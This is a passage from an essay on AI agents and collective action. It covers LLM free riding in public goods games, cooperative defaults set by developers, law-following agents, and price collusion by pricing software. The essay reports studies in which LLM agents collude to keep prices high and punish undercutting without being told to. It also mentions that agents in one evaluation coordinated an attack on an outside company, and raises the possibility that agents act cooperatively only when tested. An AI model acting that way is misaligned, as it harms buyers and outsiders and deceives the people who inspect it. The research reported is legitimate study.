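| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with a similar design gave 18.3 on average. The instructions didn't mention a goal, so o1-mini wasn't obeying a selfish principal when it explained that giving nothing would "maximize my own payoff". But not all the reasoning models free rode. At medium reasoning effort, o3-mini gave about half its tokens and always chose the group with rewards and punishments. The researchers could also afford only one run with o1-preview.

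Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, come closer to testing the argument about copies. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in 20-round games. Each round, each model had 10 points to keep or give, and each point given returned 0.8 points to each player. In some games, they falsely told each model that it was playing against itself.

Each point a model gave lowered its own payoff by 0.2, and each point its partner gave raised it by 0.8. A selfish model that accepted the evidential argument should therefore have given everything if it expected its partner to match more than a quarter of any increase. When both players had selfish instructions, all four models gave more if they thought they were playing themselves, by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. But when both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, all four models gave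 between 0.4 and 2.8 points less if they thought they were playing themselves, which the evidential argument doesn't explain.

The effect on selfish models also nearly disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped reminding the models who their opponent was. In a further test, each model actually played against three copies of itself. Among the selfish copies, knowing this led Qwen3 to give more and Llama 4 to give less, and made no significant difference to Sonnet 4. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves when they explained their choices, so there is little sign that they used the argument.

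### Generous examples and written rules

An agent that universalizes should give whether or not it has just seen others give. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that models' giving depended heavily on their surroundings. The study covered 108 games with groups of ten agents, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Some groups included one or two "anchors", simple programs that gave everything they had in every round.

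Without anchors, contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined. One anchor was roughly enough to stop the decline, and two reversed it. But agents in groups with anchors gave less relative to what they expected from others, which suggests some took advantage of the anchors' generosity.

After ten rounds, the researchers moved each agent to a single game with nine strangers. Agents that had played with anchors did not give significantly more than the rest. Gemini remained generous, while GPT-4.1 gave very little unless it had played with two anchors in a group where everyone could see each member's gifts. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. Another possible reason is that the agents may have lost much of what they had learned, since they took only a summary of their beliefs into the new game.

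Written rules can make giving more consistent, but an agent following a fixed instruction to give need not ask what would happen if everyone did the same. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared rules that six agents chose by majority vote with rules that an automated search had developed beforehand. All the agents used GPT-OSS-120B. In the public goods game, the search produced instructions to give all 10 tokens every round and to pay to punish anyone who gave less.

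The researchers scored each group on how much it gave, how many agents survived and how little they free rode. When the group got back 1.5 tokens for each one given, groups using the rules from the search scored 0.470, compared with 0.380 for groups whose agents wrote their own rules and 0.332 for groups with no rules. The researchers then cut the return to 0.75 tokens, so that giving destroyed value. Agents under the fixed rules from the search kept giving and had the lowest score, 0.477, compared with 0.536 for agents that wrote their own rules.

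An agent that asked what would happen if everyone did the same would have kept its tokens at the lower return, because if everyone gives 10 tokens, each gets back only 7.5. Agents that wrote their own rules adapted better but were reluctant to enforce them. In 30 runs across three games, they never proposed that members should pay to punish others, although one of their rules set a 5% penalty for giving too little.

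### Five newer models in the collective-risk dilemma

The collective-risk dilemma is a clearer test because the best choice for everyone changes with the risk. In the six-player version, each player starts with 40 units and keeps 20 if everyone gives a fair share of 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 36 on average when the risk of losing everything is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. An agent that universalizes and cares about average payoffs should therefore give nothing when the risk is below 50% and 20 units when it is above 50%.

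In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran 3,950 games with five models. They used neutral wording in some games, and in others they told each agent that only its own payoff mattered. This table shows average gifts when all six players used the same model.

| Player | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
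|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best if everyone does the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Four of the five models gave substantial amounts even when there was no risk and giving helped nobody. With the selfish goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna changed from giving little at low risk to giving a fair share at high risk. Haiku and Flash-Lite gave about 20 at either level. A strong dislike of risk could explain why they gave at 10% risk, but not why they gave at zero. When asked separately, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna usually identified which strategy would earn more on average, but they didn't change their play to match. They seem to have used an equal share as a default rather than working out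 what would happen if everyone made the same choice.

These models are much newer than o1-mini, but the results don't show that newer models have stopped free riding. In this game, giving can leave a player better off by helping the group avoid disaster. In Atella-Suri and Kube's one-shot public goods game, where giving always left the giver worse off, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant almost always advised giving nothing. Huynh and colleagues also chose models that companies might use to run many agents at once, rather than the most capable ones available, and used versions of Qwen and Grok that don't reason at length before answering.

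Agents that give exactly an equal share also leave no margin for a partner who gives less. Groups made up only of Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a member, they succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually gave 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, which left the group just short. Groups of Haiku agents gave slightly more than they needed to, so they could absorb the shortfall.

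Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying others that earned more. When the whole population was a single group of six agents, copying favoured Qwen, because whoever gives least in a group earns more than the other members. At a 90% risk, these populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if chance determined which models the agents used. In a population of 30 that formed new groups at random, copying favoured Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

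## Cooperative behaviour built in by developers

Claude Haiku 4.5's tendency to give an equal share when the risk was low presumably came from its training, because the researchers had told it that only its own payoff mattered. Developers could also deliberately build in a cooperative default, which is behaviour that favours the group and is set by an agent's developer rather than its user. One decision by a developer can then replace millions of decisions by users, each of whom might do better by free riding.

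### How computers share a crowded link

Computers have followed a cooperative default since the late 1980s. In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers send data in packets, and a router discards packets when it receives more than it can forward. Senders that got no reply resent the packets, so the links filled with copies.

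Van Jacobson, a researcher at the laboratory, and Michael Karels described a remedy in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988). Each sender treats a lost packet as a sign that the link is full. In simplified form, a sender sends one more packet each round trip than it did in the last, and halves the number whenever it loses a packet.

Suppose two senders share a link that can carry 22 packets per round trip, and A starts far ahead of B.

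| Round trip | A sends | B sends | Total | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | 24 | Both lose packets and halve |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | Both add one per round trip |
| 7 | 16 | 8 | 24 | Both halve |
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 12 | Both add one per round trip |
| 14 | 14 | 10 | 24 | Both halve |
| 21 | 13 | 11 | 24 | Both halve |

When two senders each halve the number of packets they send, the gap between them also halves. Adding one packet each leaves the gap unchanged, so repeating both steps moves them towards equal shares without exchanging a message.

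A selfish sender can exploit this. Suppose A adds three packets per round trip while B still adds one. If k round trips pass between losses, each sender regains in that time what it gave up by halving:

a/2 = 3k and b/2 = k,

where a and b are what A and B send just before a loss. A therefore sends 18 packets when B sends 6. If B copies A, they are back to equal shares, but they lose packets every three round trips instead of every seven. And if nobody backed off at all, the conditions of 1986 would return.

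*Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* (Akella, Seshan and colleagues, 2002) examines what happens when every sender chooses its settings selfishly. With an older version of the congestion-control algorithm, the network still worked reasonably well, because aggressive senders lost so many packets that they slowed themselves down. With newer versions, which recovered from losses more easily, selfish settings made the network very inefficient. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain why the internet has kept working.

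A better explanation is that the algorithm is part of the operating system, where few people know it exists and fewer would bother to change it. The company that writes the operating system also has millions of customers who share links with one another, so a greedy setting would hurt many of them. Network operators can also limit the damage by giving each connection its own queue, so that a greedy connection delays only itself.

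The default has weakened somewhat, mostly because of developers rather than users. Web browsers began to open several connections at once, and a browser with six connections gets about six sevenths of a link it shares with a single connection. In 2016 Google introduced an algorithm called BBR, which estimates a link's capacity instead of relying on lost packets. Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) modelled earlier measurements in which one BBR connection took about 40% of a link even against 16 conventional ones, when an equal share would have been 6%. BBR had the legitimate purpose of reducing delays, and Google has since revised it to share better. But YouTube's viewers were the first to benefit, while other people's connections got less of the links they shared.

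### Cars that might sacrifice their owners

A polite connection delays its user by a fraction of a second. Driverless cars raised the question of whether people would accept a default that might kill them. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed Americans about cars that could save several pedestrians only by killing a passenger. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to buy a car that would protect them and their families. They also resisted regulation. Their median likelihood of buying a car, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one.

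An example shows why this is a free-rider problem. Suppose 10 million people are passengers and pedestrians equally often, and 100 such crashes happen each year. If every car protects its passenger, 1,000 pedestrians die, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each person. If every car minimises deaths, 100 passengers die and the risk is 1 in 100,000. Yet an owner who switches to a protective car lowers their risk by 1 in 100,000, whatever other people drive.

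Later work gives firmer support to the finding that people approve of cars that minimise deaths than to the finding that they are reluctant to buy them. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues collected about 40 million decisions from people around the world and found a strong preference for saving more lives, though the website's visitors were not a representative sample and their choices had no consequences for them. Martin, Kusev and van Schaik (2021) reported that people were more willing to buy a car that minimises deaths when the question made them consider the pedestrians' position as well as the passenger's, so the original reluctance may depend partly on how researchers asked. None of these studies observed real purchases.

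Critics also objected that a car will almost never face a choice between killing one known person and killing ten. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan replied in 2019 with the example of bull bars, rigid metal bars on the front of a vehicle that protect it in a collision but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. No driver decides to kill anyone by fitting a bull bar, but more pedestrians die when many drivers have one, and European regulators restricted them for that reason. A driverless car makes similar choices whenever it decides how much room to leave a cyclist. Buyers won't notice choices this small, so a considerate default should be easier to keep than the 2016 surveys suggest.

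Since 2021, German law has set part of the default for autonomous cars by requiring them to put human life first when some harm is unavoidable, and not to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The law doesn't specify how much risk a passenger should bear for a pedestrian. Robotaxis may make that question less pressing, because riders don't choose the car's software, and an operator that has to pay for injuries both inside and outside the car has a reason to take both into account.

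### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI assistants affect outsiders in many more ways than cars do, so their developers describe general principles in public documents. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, and its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that acting with care includes attending to the people affected. OpenAI also added a default that models should follow relevant social norms, which might cover conventions such as obeying robots.txt files.

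Users can switch off some of this cooperative behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which only OpenAI can change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The change may make little difference in practice, since users could already authorise many side effects and OpenAI's firm safety limits still apply.

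Anthropic's guidance is more explicit about society. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) distinguish Claude's principals from other people whose interests it should consider. When their interests conflict, they want Claude to behave like a contractor who builds what clients want but "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". They ask Claude to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a harm is, and whether it would happen anyway.

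These factors point in different directions when a harm is significant only when added up across many people. In the thousand-person fund, keeping £1 saves the principal 99p and costs the other members £9.99 in total. The harm is certain and widespread, but nobody loses more than a penny, and most of the shortfall would exist whatever this agent decided. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", which would normally include whether to give money to a fund.

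Because so many people use Claude, Askell and colleagues describe its responses as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggest imagining the same message coming from 1,000 users. This exercise could be extended to cases like the fund, where it would be a form of universalization and would favour giving. But they introduce it to deal with misuse, such as when most people ask a question about dangerous chemicals innocently and a few do not. They come closer to counting small effects when they warn that nudging many users towards Claude's own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

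Neither developer's general principles specify how much of its principal's money or time an agent should give up for a public good. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version, aimed to prevent "serious harm to users or others", which would not include the loss of a penny. Anthropic forbids Claude to do seven things under any instructions, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass killing, but these are also grave acts rather than small contributions to a large problem.

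OpenAI would probably object to an agent that quietly gave its user's money away. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. It also encourages the model to raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect. A more acceptable default might therefore be to tell the user about the fund and offer to sign an assurance contract for them.

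### Will users switch to a more selfish agent?

Suppose five companies each supply agents to 200 of the thousand people. If one company makes all its agents give, each of its users pays £1 and gets back £2 from that company's 200 contributions, whatever the other companies do. A company that wanted the best for its users as a group would therefore make its agents give. Its users would gain from this only if there were more than 100 of them, or more than 500 if each pound produced £2 of benefit in total instead of £10.

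The main strength of cooperative defaults is that they move the decision to somebody who controls enough contributions to care about the total. But a user who leaves for a sixth product that always keeps the pound gains 99p, and the sixth company can advertise this. Few people would change products for 99p. If their agent faced 300 such choices a year, though, they would save £297 by switching, and an AI agent could compare products and move their data in minutes. Congestion control has lasted because the potential gain from abandoning it is small and hard to see, whereas users could easily add up their agent's contributions from a bank statement.

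Bariach (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, compares well-behaved agents to fishing boats that turn back after a warning about whales. If ninety boats out of a hundred return empty and the other ten come home with a catch, fewer may turn back next time. Bariach argues for working as hard on the rules and incentives of the places where agents meet as on the agents themselves.

A tax or toll avoids this problem because it applies no matter which agent a person uses. If the law required everyone to pay £1 into the fund, the selfish product would save its users nothing unless it helped them evade the charge.

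Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, make switching easier still. Someone who wants to remove a cooperative default can retrain the model or give it new instructions, and share the result. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw that access, but it can't disable a copy on a user's own computer, so defaults are weakest for the people most determined to avoid them. Regulating what people do with their agents still works in these cases, as long as the authorities can find the person responsible.

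### The case for agents that users control

Open weights also protect users from developers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the companies which dominate search, shopping and social media will by default control AI agents too. These "platform agents" would know their users intimately and could steer them towards products that earn the platform money. Users would find it hard to switch, because a new agent would have to relearn years of preferences. A developer that can make an agent contribute to a public good can use the same power to make it favour the developer's own shop.

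Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates" that act only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or a private server. They think open-weight models are likely to be essential, because it isn't safe to build these agents entirely on models that a company can withdraw or alter. They also want public funding for models and computing power, and rules to stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

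Their strongest objection to cooperative defaults is that built-in limits let companies enforce their own rules, legitimate or not, before a user can act. Engineers could settle congestion control among themselves because almost everyone wants the internet to work, but people disagree far more about how much to spend on the climate, policing or foreign aid. If a company sets its agents to support one of these, it in effect levies a small tax that nobody voted for. Letting users opt out makes the default easier to justify but also makes free riding easier.

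Outside scrutiny of these choices is still limited. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* criticises Anthropic for not explaining how it will reconcile its ideals with its commercial obligations. A company with such obligations might prefer defaults that cost other people money, and voters can't remove it for choosing badly as they can a legislature.

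Kapoor and colleagues concede that their agent advocates don't address collective action problems, but add that the agents don't necessarily make them worse. The second claim is too optimistic for public goods that now depend on people's habits. For example, they list as a benefit that an agent can spare its user targeted adverts, but those adverts pay for many websites.

They do propose digital clearinghouses, which could help. These would sit between agents, much as payment networks sit between banks, to prevent fraud and to monitor and reduce harm to outsiders. An agent might need a credential to trade through one, identifying a person or company that could be held responsible. This resembles a router with a separate queue for each connection. The agent remains loyal, but other parties can refuse to deal with it unless it follows common rules. A clearinghouse could also charge for the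 harm each transaction does to outsiders, provided that agents couldn't easily trade elsewhere.

### What the agent has to know

Jacobson's algorithm works partly because a lost packet gives each sender a timely signal about the total load without extra monitoring. Most public goods provide no such signal. An agent that books a flight can't observe the effect of the extra emissions, so a default to "consider the climate" gives it little guidance.

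A developer could instead give the agent a price for harm to others, such as £50 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose a flight costs £100 and emits 200 kilograms, while a train costs £105 and emits 20. The agent counts the flight as £110 and the train as £106, so it books the train. Its principal pays £5 more, and the world avoids £9 of harm.

A carbon tax of £50 a tonne would lead a fully loyal agent to the same choice. It would also raise revenue, and everybody would face the same price whichever product they chose. But a tax requires the government to pass a law and measure emissions, which would make no sense for every small nuisance. An agent that knows its principal's plans could postpone a large download until the evening, or avoid booking three restaurant tables when the principal needs only one. Built-in defaults are best suited to courtesies like these, which depend on the details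 of the situation, require little sacrifice and are too minor for officials to track.

### Who checks that the default works?

Outsiders can compare an agent's behaviour with its developer's published principles, but publication doesn't give them a right to have those principles followed. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Anthropic's constitution as an alignment tool, not a binding statement of the company's beliefs or a source of legal liability. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Model Spec describes. Both companies can also change their documents at any time.

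The government could make some defaults compulsory, as it has with catalytic converters in cars. A converter costs the driver money and mostly benefits other people, so the law requires manufacturers to fit one. Inspecting a few dozen manufacturers is much easier than inspecting hundreds of millions of drivers. Inspecting AI developers would likewise be easier than inspecting their users, and frontier AI laws already place duties on developers rather than users.

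But manufacturers may cheat for their customers' benefit. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Drivers had little reason to complain, since the cars performed well on the road. An AI developer could likewise advertise an agent as cooperative even though it behaves selfishly outside tests. Inspectors would therefore have to examine how agents behave in ordinary use, which raises harder privacy questions than measuring exhaust fumes.

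### Agents that must obey the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. This constraint leaves the choice of public goods to legislatures. They call an agent that would break the law for its principal an "AI henchman". Developers wouldn't need to translate each statute into code, because language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them the rights of a person.

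Certified agents that refuse to help with tax evasion would make taxes easier to enforce. Suppose the law charges each of the thousand people £1 for the fund, and the tax authority can audit 50 of them. A selfish person who evades the tax has a one in twenty chance of being caught, so only a fine above £20 would deter them. If 900 people used certified agents, the authority could direct all 50 audits at the other 100. Their chance of being caught would rise to one in two, and a fine just above £2 would be enough. This assumes that the 900 don't evade the tax by filling in the form themselves.

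Developers have moved partly in this direction. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October revision put more emphasis on breaches of applicable law when explaining the purpose of its root-level rules. Askell and colleagues list the rule of law as one of the values Claude must weigh, along with privacy, political freedom and others, so it is not an absolute limit. Developers have some reason for caution, because laws contradict one another across borders, some are unjust, and people break minor ones every day without much harm. An agent that enforced every parking rule against its own user would soon lose that user to a competitor. To address these problems, O'Keefe and colleagues concentrate on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, but many of the rules that fund public goods, such as those on licence fees and local charges, fall outside that core.

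Law-following agents would also make an oppressive government's orders easier to carry out, because officials and citizens could no longer resist by quietly failing to comply. And following the law doesn't prevent free riding where no law requires people to contribute. If contributions to the fund are voluntary, a law-following agent whose principal wants only to be better off will keep the pound.

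## Agents that cooperate against outsiders

Helping agents cooperate can harm outsiders, people who are affected by an agreement but have no part in it. Sellers who want to fix prices face the same problem as people paying into a fund. A high market price benefits every seller, including one that did nothing to keep it high, and each can gain by undercutting the others. Sellers see undercutting as free riding, but it keeps prices down for buyers.

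### A cartel of two shops

Suppose two shops sell identical boxes of paper that cost the shops £4 each. Buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. They buy 100 − 10p boxes a day in total, where p is the lower price in pounds, so they buy 50 boxes at £5 and 30 at £7. The buyers' gain is what the boxes are worth to them minus what they pay.

| Prices | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit | Buyers' gain |
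|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge £7 | £45 | £45 | £45 |
| A charges £5, B charges £7 | £50 | 0 | £125 |
| Both charge £5 | £25 | £25 | £125 |

Each shop does better by charging £5, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shops cooperate and both charge £7, they gain £40 between them and the buyers lose £80. Of that loss, £60 is the extra £2 buyers pay on each of 30 boxes. The other £20 comes from the 20 boxes they no longer buy, although each was worth more than £5 to them.

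The shops compete again every day, which makes cooperation easier. If A cuts its price today and B matches it tomorrow, A gains £5 today and loses £20 on each later day that both charge £5. B's threat to match the cut is believable because B would sell nothing if it stayed at £7. With ten shops, a shop that undercuts the rest gains £41 on the first day and then loses only £4 a day, so low prices would have to last more than ten days to deter it.

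Courts refuse to enforce price-fixing contracts, so cartels have had to rely on such threats. AI agents could give them better tools, because anything that helps agents keep promises to one another can also help them keep promises that harm outsiders. Each shop's agent could inspect the other's code and charge £7 only if the other program did the same. Shops could also sign an assurance contract that raised prices once every shop had signed. Any shop that cheated could lose a deposit held in escrow, without a court's help.

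Agents can also coordinate on things other than prices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated an attack on an outside company.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Pricing software may be able to collude without an agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of the estimated profit from each of 15 prices, given what both sellers had charged in the previous period. It first chose prices at random, then gradually settled on whatever had been most profitable. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to collude.

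The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. Average profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, typically by about 13% if both had been charging 1.78. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The program that cut first ended up worse off in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and their profits stayed close to the competitive level.

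Larger groups colluded less. The programs captured 85% of the possible extra profit with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

### German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of petrol stations in Germany. AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations must disclose their prices, so the software can easily track competitors.

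Nobody published a list of stations that used the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. In a summary with the same title, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that they looked for sudden changes in four habits, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it responded to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two habits changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test. To separate the effect of the software from other differences between stations, they used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it.

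Adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40%. If a station earned 8 cents on a litre sold at €1.40, that increase would add about 3 cents to the price.

Better demand prediction alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it would also have benefited stations with no competitors. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Still, Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing, and they could not tell whether competing stations used the same supplier's software.

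### Language models setting prices

Language models can set prices without the long training that Calvano's programs needed. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw past prices and wrote notes for their later selves but could not communicate. The researchers used instructions that repeated that profit was the main goal in 21 runs, and instructions that included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales in another 21.

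Prices exceeded the competitive level under both sets of instructions and were much higher under the first. The researchers repeated the test with the first set in February 2026, using GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. The agents captured about 43% of the possible extra profit.

Fear of a price war explains part of this. When the researchers replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, it charged more, by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. The evidence that agents punished each other is weaker than in Calvano's experiment. After a rival cut its price by £1, an agent's next price was about 10p lower on average under the first instructions and 2p lower under the second. When the two agents had different instructions, the one that priced lower earned more, so free riding on the other's high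 price was still profitable. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) therefore tests whether agents punish undercutting instead of relying on prices alone.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models acting as firms divided up the sale of several goods among themselves without being told to and without communicating directly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which sellers colluded much more when they could message each other. Loyal advocates that constantly negotiate for their principals would have many opportunities to collude.

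### Would real sellers' agents do the same?

Sceptics point first to training time. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle into stable behaviour in a typical setting. That is more than 2,300 years if prices change once a day, and 19 months even if they change every minute, although the programs began raising prices much earlier. A shop could also lose a lot of money while its program experimented, or if a competitor learned to exploit the program. These objections don't apply in the same way to language models, which are already trained when a shop starts using them.

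A better objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market leaves out many real complexities. Real sellers also differ in their software, data and patience, meaning how much weight they give to future profits. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) used language models to test how much these differences matter.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
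|---|---|
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two patient agents using models of different sizes | 21% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with a lot of data and one with little | 7% |

Pairing a language model with a learning program like Calvano's prevented lasting coordination altogether, because neither could interpret the other's signals.

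Few studies have observed AI agents competing in a live market. Fish and colleagues note that several airlines, including Delta, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. But higher markups could also come from better predictions of what each customer will pay. The German study and the experiments together suggest that the danger is greatest where two or three sellers use similar software and can see each other's prices.

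### Telling agents not to collude

A seller could instruct its agent not to fix prices, but that may not be enough. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken the threat of a price war as a deterrent. Prices hardly changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

*Institutional AI* (2026) compared a written rule against collusion with outside enforcement in an experiment where two firms chose how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds. According to *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the written rule was unreliable, but enforcement worked. The same paper mentions another experiment, in which collusion fell when agents had to put down deposits that they would lose if caught colluding. Escrow can therefore be used to deter a cartel as well as to support one. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that in the experiment where sellers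 could message each other, regulatory oversight also reduced collusion, while pressure from an authority figure increased it.

The threat of damages could also deter sellers if it is large enough. In the two-shop example, buyers overpay by £60 a day on the boxes they still buy. American antitrust law lets victims recover three times their loss, which would be £180 a day, or £90 per shop. Since the cartel brings each shop an extra £20 a day, it stops being profitable once the chance of having to pay damages exceeds 22%. The shops would have to pay only if a court found that they broke the law.

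### What counts as an agreement?

Competition authorities have traditionally looked for communication between sellers. Clark and Ershov write that in most jurisdictions a company does not break the law just by adopting pricing software on its own, even if prices then rise. If two agents settle on £7 by watching each other, there may be no message to find, and neither shopkeeper may know why the price is high. Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant could ask ChatGPT whether it would collude, be told that it would not, and honestly rely on that answer.

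Starting in late 2022, renters sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. They alleged that the software had enabled landlords to collude. A federal court has approved a settlement (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants who settled also agreed to change their business practices but deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right (Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

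Federal and state authorities brought a separate case in North Carolina. Blackstone's subsidiary LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*), and the property manager Willow Bridge settled later (Law360, *Willow Bridge Reaches DOJ Deal To End Price-Fixing Claims*).

Settlements leave open whether such arrangements are legal. Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that some courts treat them as automatically unlawful while others weigh their harms against their benefits. Courts have given weight to whether the software used competitors' information. Landlords who send private data to a shared supplier are closer to a traditional cartel than shopkeepers whose agents read rivals' posted prices.

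California and New York were the first states to amend their antitrust laws to address pricing algorithms directly, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). New York's law covers rental housing. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms" in every market, meaning those that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. California's law also helps some cases get past the first stage in court. Greenberg Traurig notes that Connecticut has banned algorithmic rent-setting.

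Two shops that used the same language model and gave it each other's prices might fit California's definition. But the law still applies only if there was a conspiracy or someone coerced a seller into adopting a price. According to Mondaq, the law therefore probably doesn't make much conduct illegal that wasn't already.

Regulators could instead set rules for how agents price goods, whether or not anyone agreed to fix prices. Clark and Ershov suggest testing pricing software in simulated markets and flagging programs that respond to price cuts in order to keep prices high. Honest competitors also match price cuts, so testers would have to be careful. In the example, shop B has to match A's £5 or it sells nothing. A better test might be to tell an agent that the market will close tomorrow. If it then cuts its price from £7 to £5, it was probably charging £7 to avoid retaliation.

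Even that would not settle whether to punish its owner. A human shopkeeper may lawfully decide not to cut prices for fear of starting a price war, so the rule would hold software to a stricter standard. Reading an agent's reasoning is not a reliable test either. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a comparison in which even the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful kept prices above the competitive level.

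### Can buyers' agents fight back?

Buyers would have loyal agents too. Since the buyers lose £80 and the shops gain only £40, the buyers could pay the shops £50 a day to charge £5, and both groups would be better off. But if there are 100 buyers, each loses only 80p and would prefer the others to pay. Paying cartels to stop would also encourage new ones.

Private deals are more promising. At £7, shop A earns an average of 45p a day from each buyer, since each is equally likely to go to either shop. If a buyer's agent secretly obtained a price of £6, that buyer would buy more and A would earn 80p a day from them. The buyer would also gain 35p a day, and B wouldn't see a price cut to punish. Buyers may therefore benefit when sellers can't see one another's discounts, whereas people who give to a public good want to see that others are giving.

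Buyers' agents might also collude against a seller. Fish and colleagues tested pairs of agents in auctions for an item that both valued equally. Agents reminded that lower bids bring higher profits earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

### Which coalitions should the law allow?

In Krier's essay, the residents who jointly name a price to a polluting factory are also cooperating against an outsider. Banning every agreement that costs outsiders money would prevent such coalitions as well as cartels. It helps to ask who bears the cost and whether they had a say in the agreement.

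| Coalition | Who bears the cost | Whether they had a voice |
|---|---|---|
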